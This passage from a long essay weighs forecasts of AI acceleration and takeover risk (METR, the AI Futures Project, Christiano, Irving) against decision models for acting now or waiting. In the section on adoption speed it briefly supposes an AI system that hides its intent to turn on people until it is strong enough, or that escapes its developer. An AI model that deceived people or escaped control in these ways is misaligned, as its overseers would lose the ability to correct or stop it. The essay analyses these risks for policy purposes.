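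The report's greatest weakness is that outsiders cannot check most of it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is some support from someone who has seen the evidence, though he works for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

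NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the findings. They also pointed out that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the doubling look more impressive than it was.

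The result surprised people who follow the field closely. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

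METR measured one company's recent speed, and other people used that measurement to estimate dates. METR itself did not forecast when humans would lose control or when AI would replace human researchers.

### One group's changing dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Around the end of 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group now assumed a smaller speed-up from AI while humans still do part of the work.

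By August 2026 the dates had moved somewhat earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that developers build AI as fast as they technically can.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
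|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and use the same model, yet Eli Lifland's date for a 90 percent chance was four decades after Kokotajlo's.

One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI currently speeds up a company's programmers, *u*\* the factor at which they would no longer be needed, and *D* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles. If the doubling time stays constant, then

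time to automated coder = *D* × log₂[(*u*\* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a window of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would end in November 2027. With a present speed-up of 1.2, the upper end of METR's estimate in an earlier study, it would end in May 2029, a year later than under his best guesses. METR thought that study had underestimated the speed-up, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

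In November the group made its largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post of his that Mowshowitz quotes. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

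METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The group calculated from it that AI was now making progress about 1.7 times as fast. This number can be derived by crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4 percent. In August the group had judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. By its new calculation, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

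The group had moved its dates later when it lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, and it moved them earlier when METR's evidence led it to raise that estimate again. The November forecast still depends on this uncertain estimate. If Anthropic was progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, AI was multiplying the speed by about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

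Running the existing model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implied slower growth. Extending recent trends without the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest of these came from employees' reports of how much AI helped them, even though such reports probably exaggerate.

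These calculations agree fairly well, but most of them use data about Anthropic, so they could be wrong for the same reason. The group also kept using a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues list possible explanations for the failure without settling on one, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors. A reader can reasonably give 2027 much more weight after the November report than before without accepting that it is the most likely year.

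The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors want companies to stop, and then governments to reach an international agreement. If that happened and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

The authors think the arrival of a superhuman researcher would be close to the point of no return, though not necessarily the point itself, even if the dates are right. Companies do not know how to align such a system, and China could probably steal the method for training it. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. If that happened, a law that took 18 months to come into force would be at least six months too late, but an agreement between a few companies to slow down might come in time.

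### Christiano's forecasts

In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026, Paul Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He also saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months, though he expected much of the danger to come later (Christiano and Wiblin). In the next evening's lecture, he gave the shorter period as six to eighteen months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

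Christiano gave few numbers with these statements in November. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A steady risk of 4 percent a year would add up to about 11.5 percent over three years, so his figures imply that the yearly risk rises to about 6 percent in the second and third years.

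Christiano's reasons were about the speed of AI research. He said that October's advances in mathematics, largely driven by AI, exceeded those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. A computer can often check a proof with little computing power, while a machine learning experiment may need a great deal, and he accepted that machine learning is messier than mathematics. But AI companies are also investing far more in it. In two months he had raised his probability that progress would keep accelerating from 50 percent to about two thirds, with low confidence. He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems had done fewer than 2 percent of them acceptably a year earlier and now managed around 40 percent.

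Christiano used to expect powerful AI much later. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called his timelines "relatively modest". Christiano gave a 15 percent chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040, and that AI might or might not take over. By September 2026, he thought a catastrophe by late 2029 was about as likely as he had once thought the technology itself was by 2030.

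An estimate that Christiano gave reporters in October comes closer to measuring the window. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he saw a real chance that within six to eighteen months there would be AI systems that humans would find very hard to defeat in a fight. By then it would be too late to prepare to stop the systems by force, even if they did not try to fight humans for years.

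### Reasons to expect a longer window

Most experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The typical expert therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40 percent.

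Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system could be brilliant at AI research and still not qualify because it was a mediocre therapist or diplomat, so human researchers might become obsolete long before the panel recognised AGI. But the definition explains only part of the gap, because AI Futures gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate *all* white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and that is close to the event in the survey. The survey took place before METR's report, and the institute has since concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

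Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, found little sign of a runaway process in the figures that AI companies publish. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that OpenAI's models had shown no clear improvement on tasks from real research, which challenges anyone who infers from benchmarks that AI is about to take over research. METR's later evidence partly rebuts this argument, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump. But METR's index consists of well-specified tasks, so it does not show that AI has become good at the messier work Naam was writing about.

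The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners replaced the steam engine but kept the old layout. The large gains came around forty years later, after owners redesigned buildings and jobs around small motors on each machine. Hospitals, courts and banks may be slower still, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators limit what they can do.

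If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, human influence would erode slowly, and for many years a country could switch off its AI systems without intolerable disruption. Their argument is less reassuring about a seizure of power by AI, which could begin inside an AI company. These companies have strong reasons to adopt their own products quickly, and Anthropic apparently does. Also, if a ministry needs ten years to start using AI well, it may need nearly as long to learn how to regulate it. The time needed to prepare would then grow along with the window.

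Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems estimate the chance of various disasters. Their estimated chance that AI kills around a billion people is less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. These forecasts conflict, since killing everyone includes killing a billion people. Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a conversation about policy.

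AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, such as the loss of a thousand lives. People can check those forecasts within a few years and learn how far to trust the rest. But its figures for mass death do not show how long people have to act. If AI systems took control in 2029 and killed nobody until 2060, the low forecasts for 2030 and 2050 would look accurate, even though it had been too late to act since 2029 or earlier.

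| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, September 2026 | catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
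| AIRO, September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050 |

None of these is a forecast of the point of no return. If that point comes before a takeover, as the argument claims, it also comes before the loss of control in Christiano's forecast, and probably much earlier than any mass deaths. It could come before or after AI research is automated, depending on whether people could still stop the companies at that stage.

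### Planning with uncertain dates

Planning only for a forecast's median date ignores the chance that the event will come much earlier. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance to a date before June 2027. By that forecast, a safety project due to finish in 2029 would be ready before the median date but would have a 10 percent chance of being about two years late or more.

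Early dates may deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify, because less work will have been done by then. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the point of no return comes in two years and an 80 percent chance that it comes in ten. If it comes early, 1,000 people will have worked on the problem for two years, or 2,000 person-years. If it comes late, the field will have grown, averaging 5,000 people over ten years, or 50,000 person-years. Suppose also that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. One more person-year is then 25 times as valuable if the date is early. After weighting by probability, a person-year spent preparing for the early date is still about six times as valuable (0.2 × 25 against 0.8 × 1).

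This calculation assumes an extra year of work is equally usable in both cases. If only one project in ten could finish within two years, the value of preparing for the early date would fall from 5 to 0.5, below the 0.8 for the late one. The case for concentrating on early dates therefore depends on finding remedies that can be ready quickly. Protecting AI models against theft and agreeing in advance on when to pause are better candidates than founding a new academic discipline.

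People who prepare for an early date can turn to slower projects if that date passes without a disaster, but those projects would then start late. If the point of no return is ten years away, a nine-year research programme that starts in two years will finish a year too late. A single researcher may have to choose between the two kinds of work, while a government or a large foundation can pay for both at once.

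Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long should humanity pass the point of no return in 2027, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later. He considers passing that point in 2027 realistic, though unlikely. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures team does, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected course of events.

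Suppose a safety organisation with six years of funding expects AI research to be automated in 2027 and spends all its money by the end of that year. If automation doesn't come until 2031, the organisation will have closed, and its staff will have found other jobs, four years before they are most needed. It could instead spend half the money on work that would help in 2027 and keep the other three years of funding to support a smaller staff through 2031, at about three quarters of its present budget.

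## Acting now against waiting to learn more

People who postpone a decision about AI will know more when they make it, but they may be able to do less. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many things depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology call this Collingridge's dilemma.

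American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Some doctors warned that it would poison people, but they had little data. By the time researchers had good evidence, carmakers had spent decades designing engines for the fuel. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s and banned it from road vehicles only in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

In this case people did eventually fix the mistake. Collingridge thought late control would be costly and slow, while people who call AI risk urgent think it may be impossible. He also advised people to prefer decisions whose errors they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than act early on their best guess, because he expected them to guess wrong.

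The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

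Evidence emerges slowly, partly because companies keep much of it private. Their internal models are often more capable than the ones outsiders can study. Tests can also miss faults that appear when people use the models. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

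The same work gives an example of a rule that may already be out of date. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by how much computation developers used to train them. Developers have since found that letting a model compute for longer before it answers also improves it, so a dangerous model could fall below a threshold based on training alone. But a legislature that waited for the technology to settle might never act, since major laws take years to pass and the best models improve noticeably every month.

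### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible choice. Suppose a dam would be worth 60 to a region. The valley it would flood is worth 100 if a rare species lives there, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, and nothing otherwise. If people have to choose today, they should build the dam, because 60 is more than the valley's expected value of 50.

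Now suppose a one-year survey would show whether the species is there. Half the time people would keep a valley worth 100, and half the time they would build a dam worth 60, for an average of 80. That is 20 more than they would get by building the dam now, so they should wait if they would lose less than 20 from a year's delay. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

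People who want to slow AI down can compare building superintelligence to flooding a valley, which cannot be undone. If developers hold off, they can still build it later, but if they build it and lose control, nobody can go back. Their opponents can reply that regulation can also be hard to reverse. A law that bans some kind of AI may create an agency to enforce it and companies that profit from it, and both will lobby to keep it. The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), where lasting environmental damage is a reason to act sooner and unrecoverable spending on prevention is a reason to act later.

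A bad law and a catastrophe are seldom equally permanent. A later government can repeal the law, even if it takes thirty years, but nobody can reverse extinction. On the other hand, a law is certain to have drawbacks once it passes, and the catastrophe might never have happened anyway. Option value therefore doesn't favour either side without an estimate of how likely each mistake is, how much harm it would do and how long the harm would last.

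### A worked threshold

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate, but only illustrate, how these quantities combine. Suppose the danger is real with probability *p* and would then cause a loss *L*. A measure costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the loss. People can take the measure now or wait until they know whether the danger is real. If they wait and it is real, they can still act only with probability *w*.

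If people act now, their expected total cost is

*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

If they wait, they pay nothing when the danger turns out to be imaginary. When it is real, they pay for the measure and suffer the reduced loss if the window is still open, and suffer the whole loss if it is not:

*p*[*w*(*c* + (1 − *e*)*L*) + (1 − *w*)*L*]

Acting now is better when the first total is smaller, which works out as

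*c* < *p*·*e*·*L*·(1 − *w*)/(1 − *p*·*w*)

The table shows the most that people should pay to act now if the loss is 100 and the measure removes half of it.

| Chance that the danger is real | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 17 | 25 |

Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a measure that costs 2 would cut the expected loss from 10 to 5. The measure passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but whether to take it now depends on how likely it is to remain available while people learn whether the danger is real. If that chance is 90 percent, they should wait, because the expected total cost is 7 if they act now and about 5.7 if they wait. If the chance is only 50 percent, the expected total cost of waiting is 7.6, and they should act now. Someone can therefore believe that a danger is serious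 and a measure is good value, and still be right to wait.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Waiting reveals the whole truth. If people learned nothing by waiting, they would face the same decision later with less chance of being able to act on it. The threshold in the 10 percent row would then be 5 whatever *w* was. Partial learning gives a threshold in between.
- The measure works equally well later. If better knowledge would let people remove 80 percent of the loss instead of 50, the threshold at *w* = 0.5 would fall from 2.6 to about 1.1, and at *w* = 0.9 people should not act early at any price. If the measure would cost more later, because more businesses depended on AI by then, the threshold would rise.
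- People act once they know the danger is real. If they would fail to do so half the time, a *w* of 0.9 would in effect be 0.45, and the threshold would rise from 0.55 to 2.9.
- The cost is the same whether or not the danger is real. If people could cancel the measure and recover part of the cost on learning that the danger was imaginary, they could afford to act on a more expensive one. If they could not repeal it, *c* would have to include every later year of needless restriction, and fewer measures would pass.
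- The measure changes neither what people learn nor how long the window stays open. Measures that produce evidence or buy time are worth more than the formula implies. Those that drive research into secrecy are worth less.

The cost also has to include any benefits people lose because AI arrives later, which Bostrom has modelled separately. The value of *w* is easy to overestimate because it applies only to the cases in which the danger is real. If AI is most dangerous when it improves very fast, the window will close soonest in those cases, and a forecaster who also averages over slow, harmless futures will set *w* too high.

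Paul Christiano's main reason for slowing down now is to gain time. He thinks developers should probably slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it will matter more (Christiano and Wiblin). In the example, suppose such a slowdown raised *w* from 0.5 to 0.9 but removed none of the danger itself. People who were waiting to decide on the measure that costs 2 would then expect a total cost of 5.7 instead of 7.6, so the slowdown would be worth up to 1.9.

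Other early measures mainly produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, recommends that policymakers set up systems for developers to report what they find. A government could require such reporting without first deciding how dangerous AI is, and could drop the requirement fairly easily.

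### Whether better evidence will arrive in time

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the assumption that people can wait for a clear sign. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

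Yudkowsky concluded that the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that evidence about AGI would always be like the smoke. Experts would keep disputing what the signs meant however close AGI came, and no event would make it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once.

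Yudkowsky gave historical reasons for expecting this. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky chose cases in which experts were surprised, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" and been right. The cases show that experts can be confident that something is far off when it isn't, so their confidence is poor evidence, but they don't show that it is near.

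He also asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. Most of the panel had just agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence only two of them offered answers, both tentative. A survey of 352 researchers suggested that longer-range forecasts were no more reliable. Researchers asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years, while those asked about every *occupation* gave the same chance within 121 years. One reader replied that the second group had first answered questions about several particular occupations, and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them.

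Yudkowsky thought that even an unmistakable sign might not help much, because governments and organisations that handle a problem very badly before a warning will usually handle it badly afterwards. He suggested that anyone who feels too uncertain to act should imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same probability that they do, and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel much easier, something other than uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is holding them back.

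Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools make them practise. On this view, governments and companies could agree in advance which events will trigger which responses. Several AI developers have made such "if-then" commitments, promising specific safeguards once their models reach certain abilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures are voluntary.

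The events of 2026 partly tested Yudkowsky's prediction. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, called the attack on Hugging Face the clearest case yet of a "massive, blaring warning shot". The two writers in Breakthrough Journal compared it to a test flight. The evidence was as open to dispute as Yudkowsky had expected. But he had also expected the heads of leading AI research groups to keep dismissing fears of extinction until the end. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and by November the heads of several AI companies were publicly debating how people could stay in control. People can evidently respond to ambiguous warnings, though so far they have done so only for weeks at a time.

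In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Geoffrey Irving (2026) applies similar reasoning to the size of the danger. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a post he has since left. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether that happens. He does not claim the number is precise, because it reflects several basic disputes about AI that he expects to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause now.

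In an interview with Tom Reed, a host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving discussed one reason the answers may come late. According to Reed's summary, the leading companies have plausible plans for aligning superintelligence, but all the evidence that the plans work comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. If the plans fail only for stronger models, people would find out only by building one, and by then it may be too late to use the result. Waiting would then teach people almost nothing in time, and with Irving's 50 percent they should be willing to give up as much as 25 in the example, however long the window seemed likely to last.

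Some of the open questions are easier to settle than that. Irving's largest uncertainty about timing is whether models will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. Researchers can study this in existing models. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, but he grants that it might take 10 to 20. If it does, two more years of research would use up much less of the time before it arrives.

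Open disputes also give little support to Irving's figure of 50 percent. If a catastrophe requires three disputed claims to be true, and each independently has a 50 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 12.5 percent. That would still justify accepting a loss of up to about 6 if waiting taught people nothing in time. Irving also warns against diverting urgent discussions into difficult disputes, but people need to settle some of them to know what to do. For example, a pause by the most careful companies helps if they need time for safety research, but it may do harm if less careful companies use the time to overtake them.

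Irving thinks a slowdown is achievable. In the interview transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he guesses that fewer than ten people could slow AI development if they all agreed to, though he expects that getting them to agree would be hard.

### Which work to do first

Some work can be done now and some can be left until later. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Toby Ord examined which kinds of work are worth more early and which are worth more late, assuming that the effort would take decades.

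His main reason for leaving some work until later was that people see distant threats poorly. In the 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that followed rules written by hand. If a safety researcher had spent that decade studying how such rules go wrong, little of the work would have applied to neural networks. Research on a specific danger is usually more useful when people can see what the danger looks like.

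Work that multiplies or directs later work is better done early. A small field can change direction more easily than a large one, and a skill is more valuable to someone who will use it for longer. Recruiting also produces more research when more time remains. Suppose a researcher can spend a year recruiting two people who are as productive as she is. If ten years remain, the three of them will do 27 person-years of research, against the 10 she would have done alone. With eighteen months left, recruiting and working alone both yield 1.5 person-years, and with less time than that, working alone yields more.

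Ord also pointed out that some work has to happen in sequence. If each of five experiments takes a year and depends on the result of the one before, a thousand researchers will need five years, just as five researchers would. Even if money pays for more projects near the end, it can't make up for a late start, so people should start long chains of work early even if they are unsure of the details.

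He recommended more effort on setting direction, building skills and growing the field over the following decade, and more direct research on particular risks after that. That decade ended in 2024, so direct research should now be taking a larger share, even on a schedule designed for a long window. If the window is as short as the AI Futures Project believes, new recruits may not finish their training in time.

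In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to start direct work sooner. He expected work to have diminishing returns and the field to grow, so an hour of work adds more while the field is small. For the same reason, he argued that the field might be neglecting scenarios in which advanced AI comes soon, though he thought them relatively unlikely.

Cotton-Barratt claimed this only when other things are equal, and Ord's point that we see distant threats poorly is one way they can be unequal. The two positions are easiest to reconcile for work that is useful whatever form the danger takes. Better protection against the theft of AI models, for instance, would help whether the first superintelligence arrived in 2028 or in 2045 with a completely different design. Much of the detailed research on today's training methods would help only in the 2028 case.

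### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly society should adopt a new technology while it is still learning whether the technology is dangerous. In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will strike at some random time. The sectors using it will then suffer damage, and some of them will be unable to switch back to the old one. With each year that passes without a disaster, people become a little more confident that the new technology is safe.

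Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the most damage that a sector can risk if adoption is to be worthwhile. When damage is expressed as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology, the limit becomes

1 + (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) × [(1 − *x*)/(*μλη*) − *x*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ)]

Here *x* is the old technology's productivity as a fraction of the new one's, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates. The chance that the new technology is dangerous is *μ*, the yearly rate of disaster if it is dangerous is *λ*, and the chance that a sector cannot switch back is *η*. People discount the future at a rate *ρ*.

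Suppose the new technology is 25 percent more productive than the old one, so *x* is 0.8, and that *μ* is 20 percent, *λ* is 5 percent a year, *η* is 50 percent and *ρ* is 5 percent. Suppose also that the old technology improves by 1 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2 percent a year, sectors should adopt it if the possible damage is below 1.6 times their output. If it improves by 4 percent a year, the limit is 1.2 times their output. About sixteen years without a disaster would halve *μ* to 10 percent, which would raise the second limit to 1.6 even if nothing else changed.

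Acemoglu and Lensman reach the counterintuitive result that people should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. In their model, damage grows with the technology's productivity, so a sector that can't switch back suffers more every year. Their published abstract limits the result to large damages, a condition missing from the 2023 working paper. They link damage to productivity because many experts expect misuse, or an existential catastrophe, to do more harm when AI is more capable.

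Companies left to themselves will adopt AI too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively conclude that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

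The case for slow adoption depends on some sectors being unable to switch back after a disaster. If they all could (*η* = 0), all of them should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The case also depends on what counts as evidence of safety. An AI system that intended to turn on people once it was strong enough would cause no disaster before then, so *μ* should fall much more slowly than it does in the model. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If developers needed customers' money and data to improve it, slow adoption would reduce future productivity as well as present output.

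The model covers the use of AI, but much of the fear about superintelligence concerns its development. Keeping AI out of hospitals and banks for ten years would slow the erosion of human influence, but it would not stop a system from escaping the company building it. The model also leaves out rival countries that might adopt the technology anyway.

Joshua Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the basic model's assumption that people learn about a technology at the same rate however widely they use it. He argues that if people discover harms mainly through real use, that is generally a reason to adopt AI faster, so that the harms appear sooner and regulators can respond. The argument is stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

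In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans therefore prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, because they can expose harms while the damage can still be limited. He also wants institutions and infrastructure that make AI easier to withdraw, which would lower *η* directly. For example, a city could try AI in one hospital and keep enough trained staff to return to working without it. Such trials would reveal errors in diagnosis or unfair treatment of some patients. But they would be of little use against a danger that appears only when systems are very capable or very widespread, and they might make everyone too confident.

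### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell has made the strongest case for waiting, though he is concerned with money more than with laws. He argues that philanthropists who care as much about future people as about present ones should often invest their money and spend it later. The reason is that financial markets reward patience, and most people are impatient. In a standard model of saving, the interest rate is

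*r* = *δ* + *θg*

where *δ* is the rate at which typical savers discount the future merely because it is in the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *δ* and *g* are both 2 percent and *θ* is 1, the interest rate is 4 percent. A patient donor's fund grows by 4 percent a year, while each dollar does about 2 percent less good because its recipients are richer. The good that the fund can do therefore grows by about 2 percent a year. It doubles in 35 years and becomes seven times as large in a century.

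Benjamin Franklin tried something similar. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions covering the next two hundred years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to about $5 million and Philadelphia's to about $2 million, even though both cities had lent money to young tradesmen.

Money saved to prevent a catastrophe is worthless for that purpose once prevention is impossible. If the chance of that happening is *h* each year, the expected good the money can do grows at about 2 percent a year minus *h*, so a donor should keep saving only while *h* is below 2 percent. Christiano's 15 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years is about 5 percent a year, and prevention might become impossible before control is lost. By his figures, money saved for this cause would lose at least 3 percent of its expected value every year. A donor who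 put the yearly chance at half a percent would still do better to save. MacAskill's doubts about living at the hinge of history would give such a donor another reason to save.

Progress in AI could itself raise investment returns. If it tripled the value of AI companies' shares, a fund that held them would have three times as much to spend just as the danger became clearer. This could justify holding some money back even if the window for action is fairly short. But the extra money would help only if there were something useful to spend it on. For example, a foundation that decides in 2029 to hire five hundred safety researchers will need others to have started training them several years earlier.

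## The cost of delaying superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical conditions. If a superintelligence could cure those conditions, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented, which would be a reason to build it quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines how strong that reason is and how much risk it could justify.

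About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of a population of eight billion. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Whether a pause saves lives overall therefore depends on how much safer it would make the launch.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, rather than an impersonal one, which also counts people who might be born later. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people can survive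 that game by not playing.

### Launching now or never

The simplest of Bostrom's models compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person about 40 more years, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

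(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

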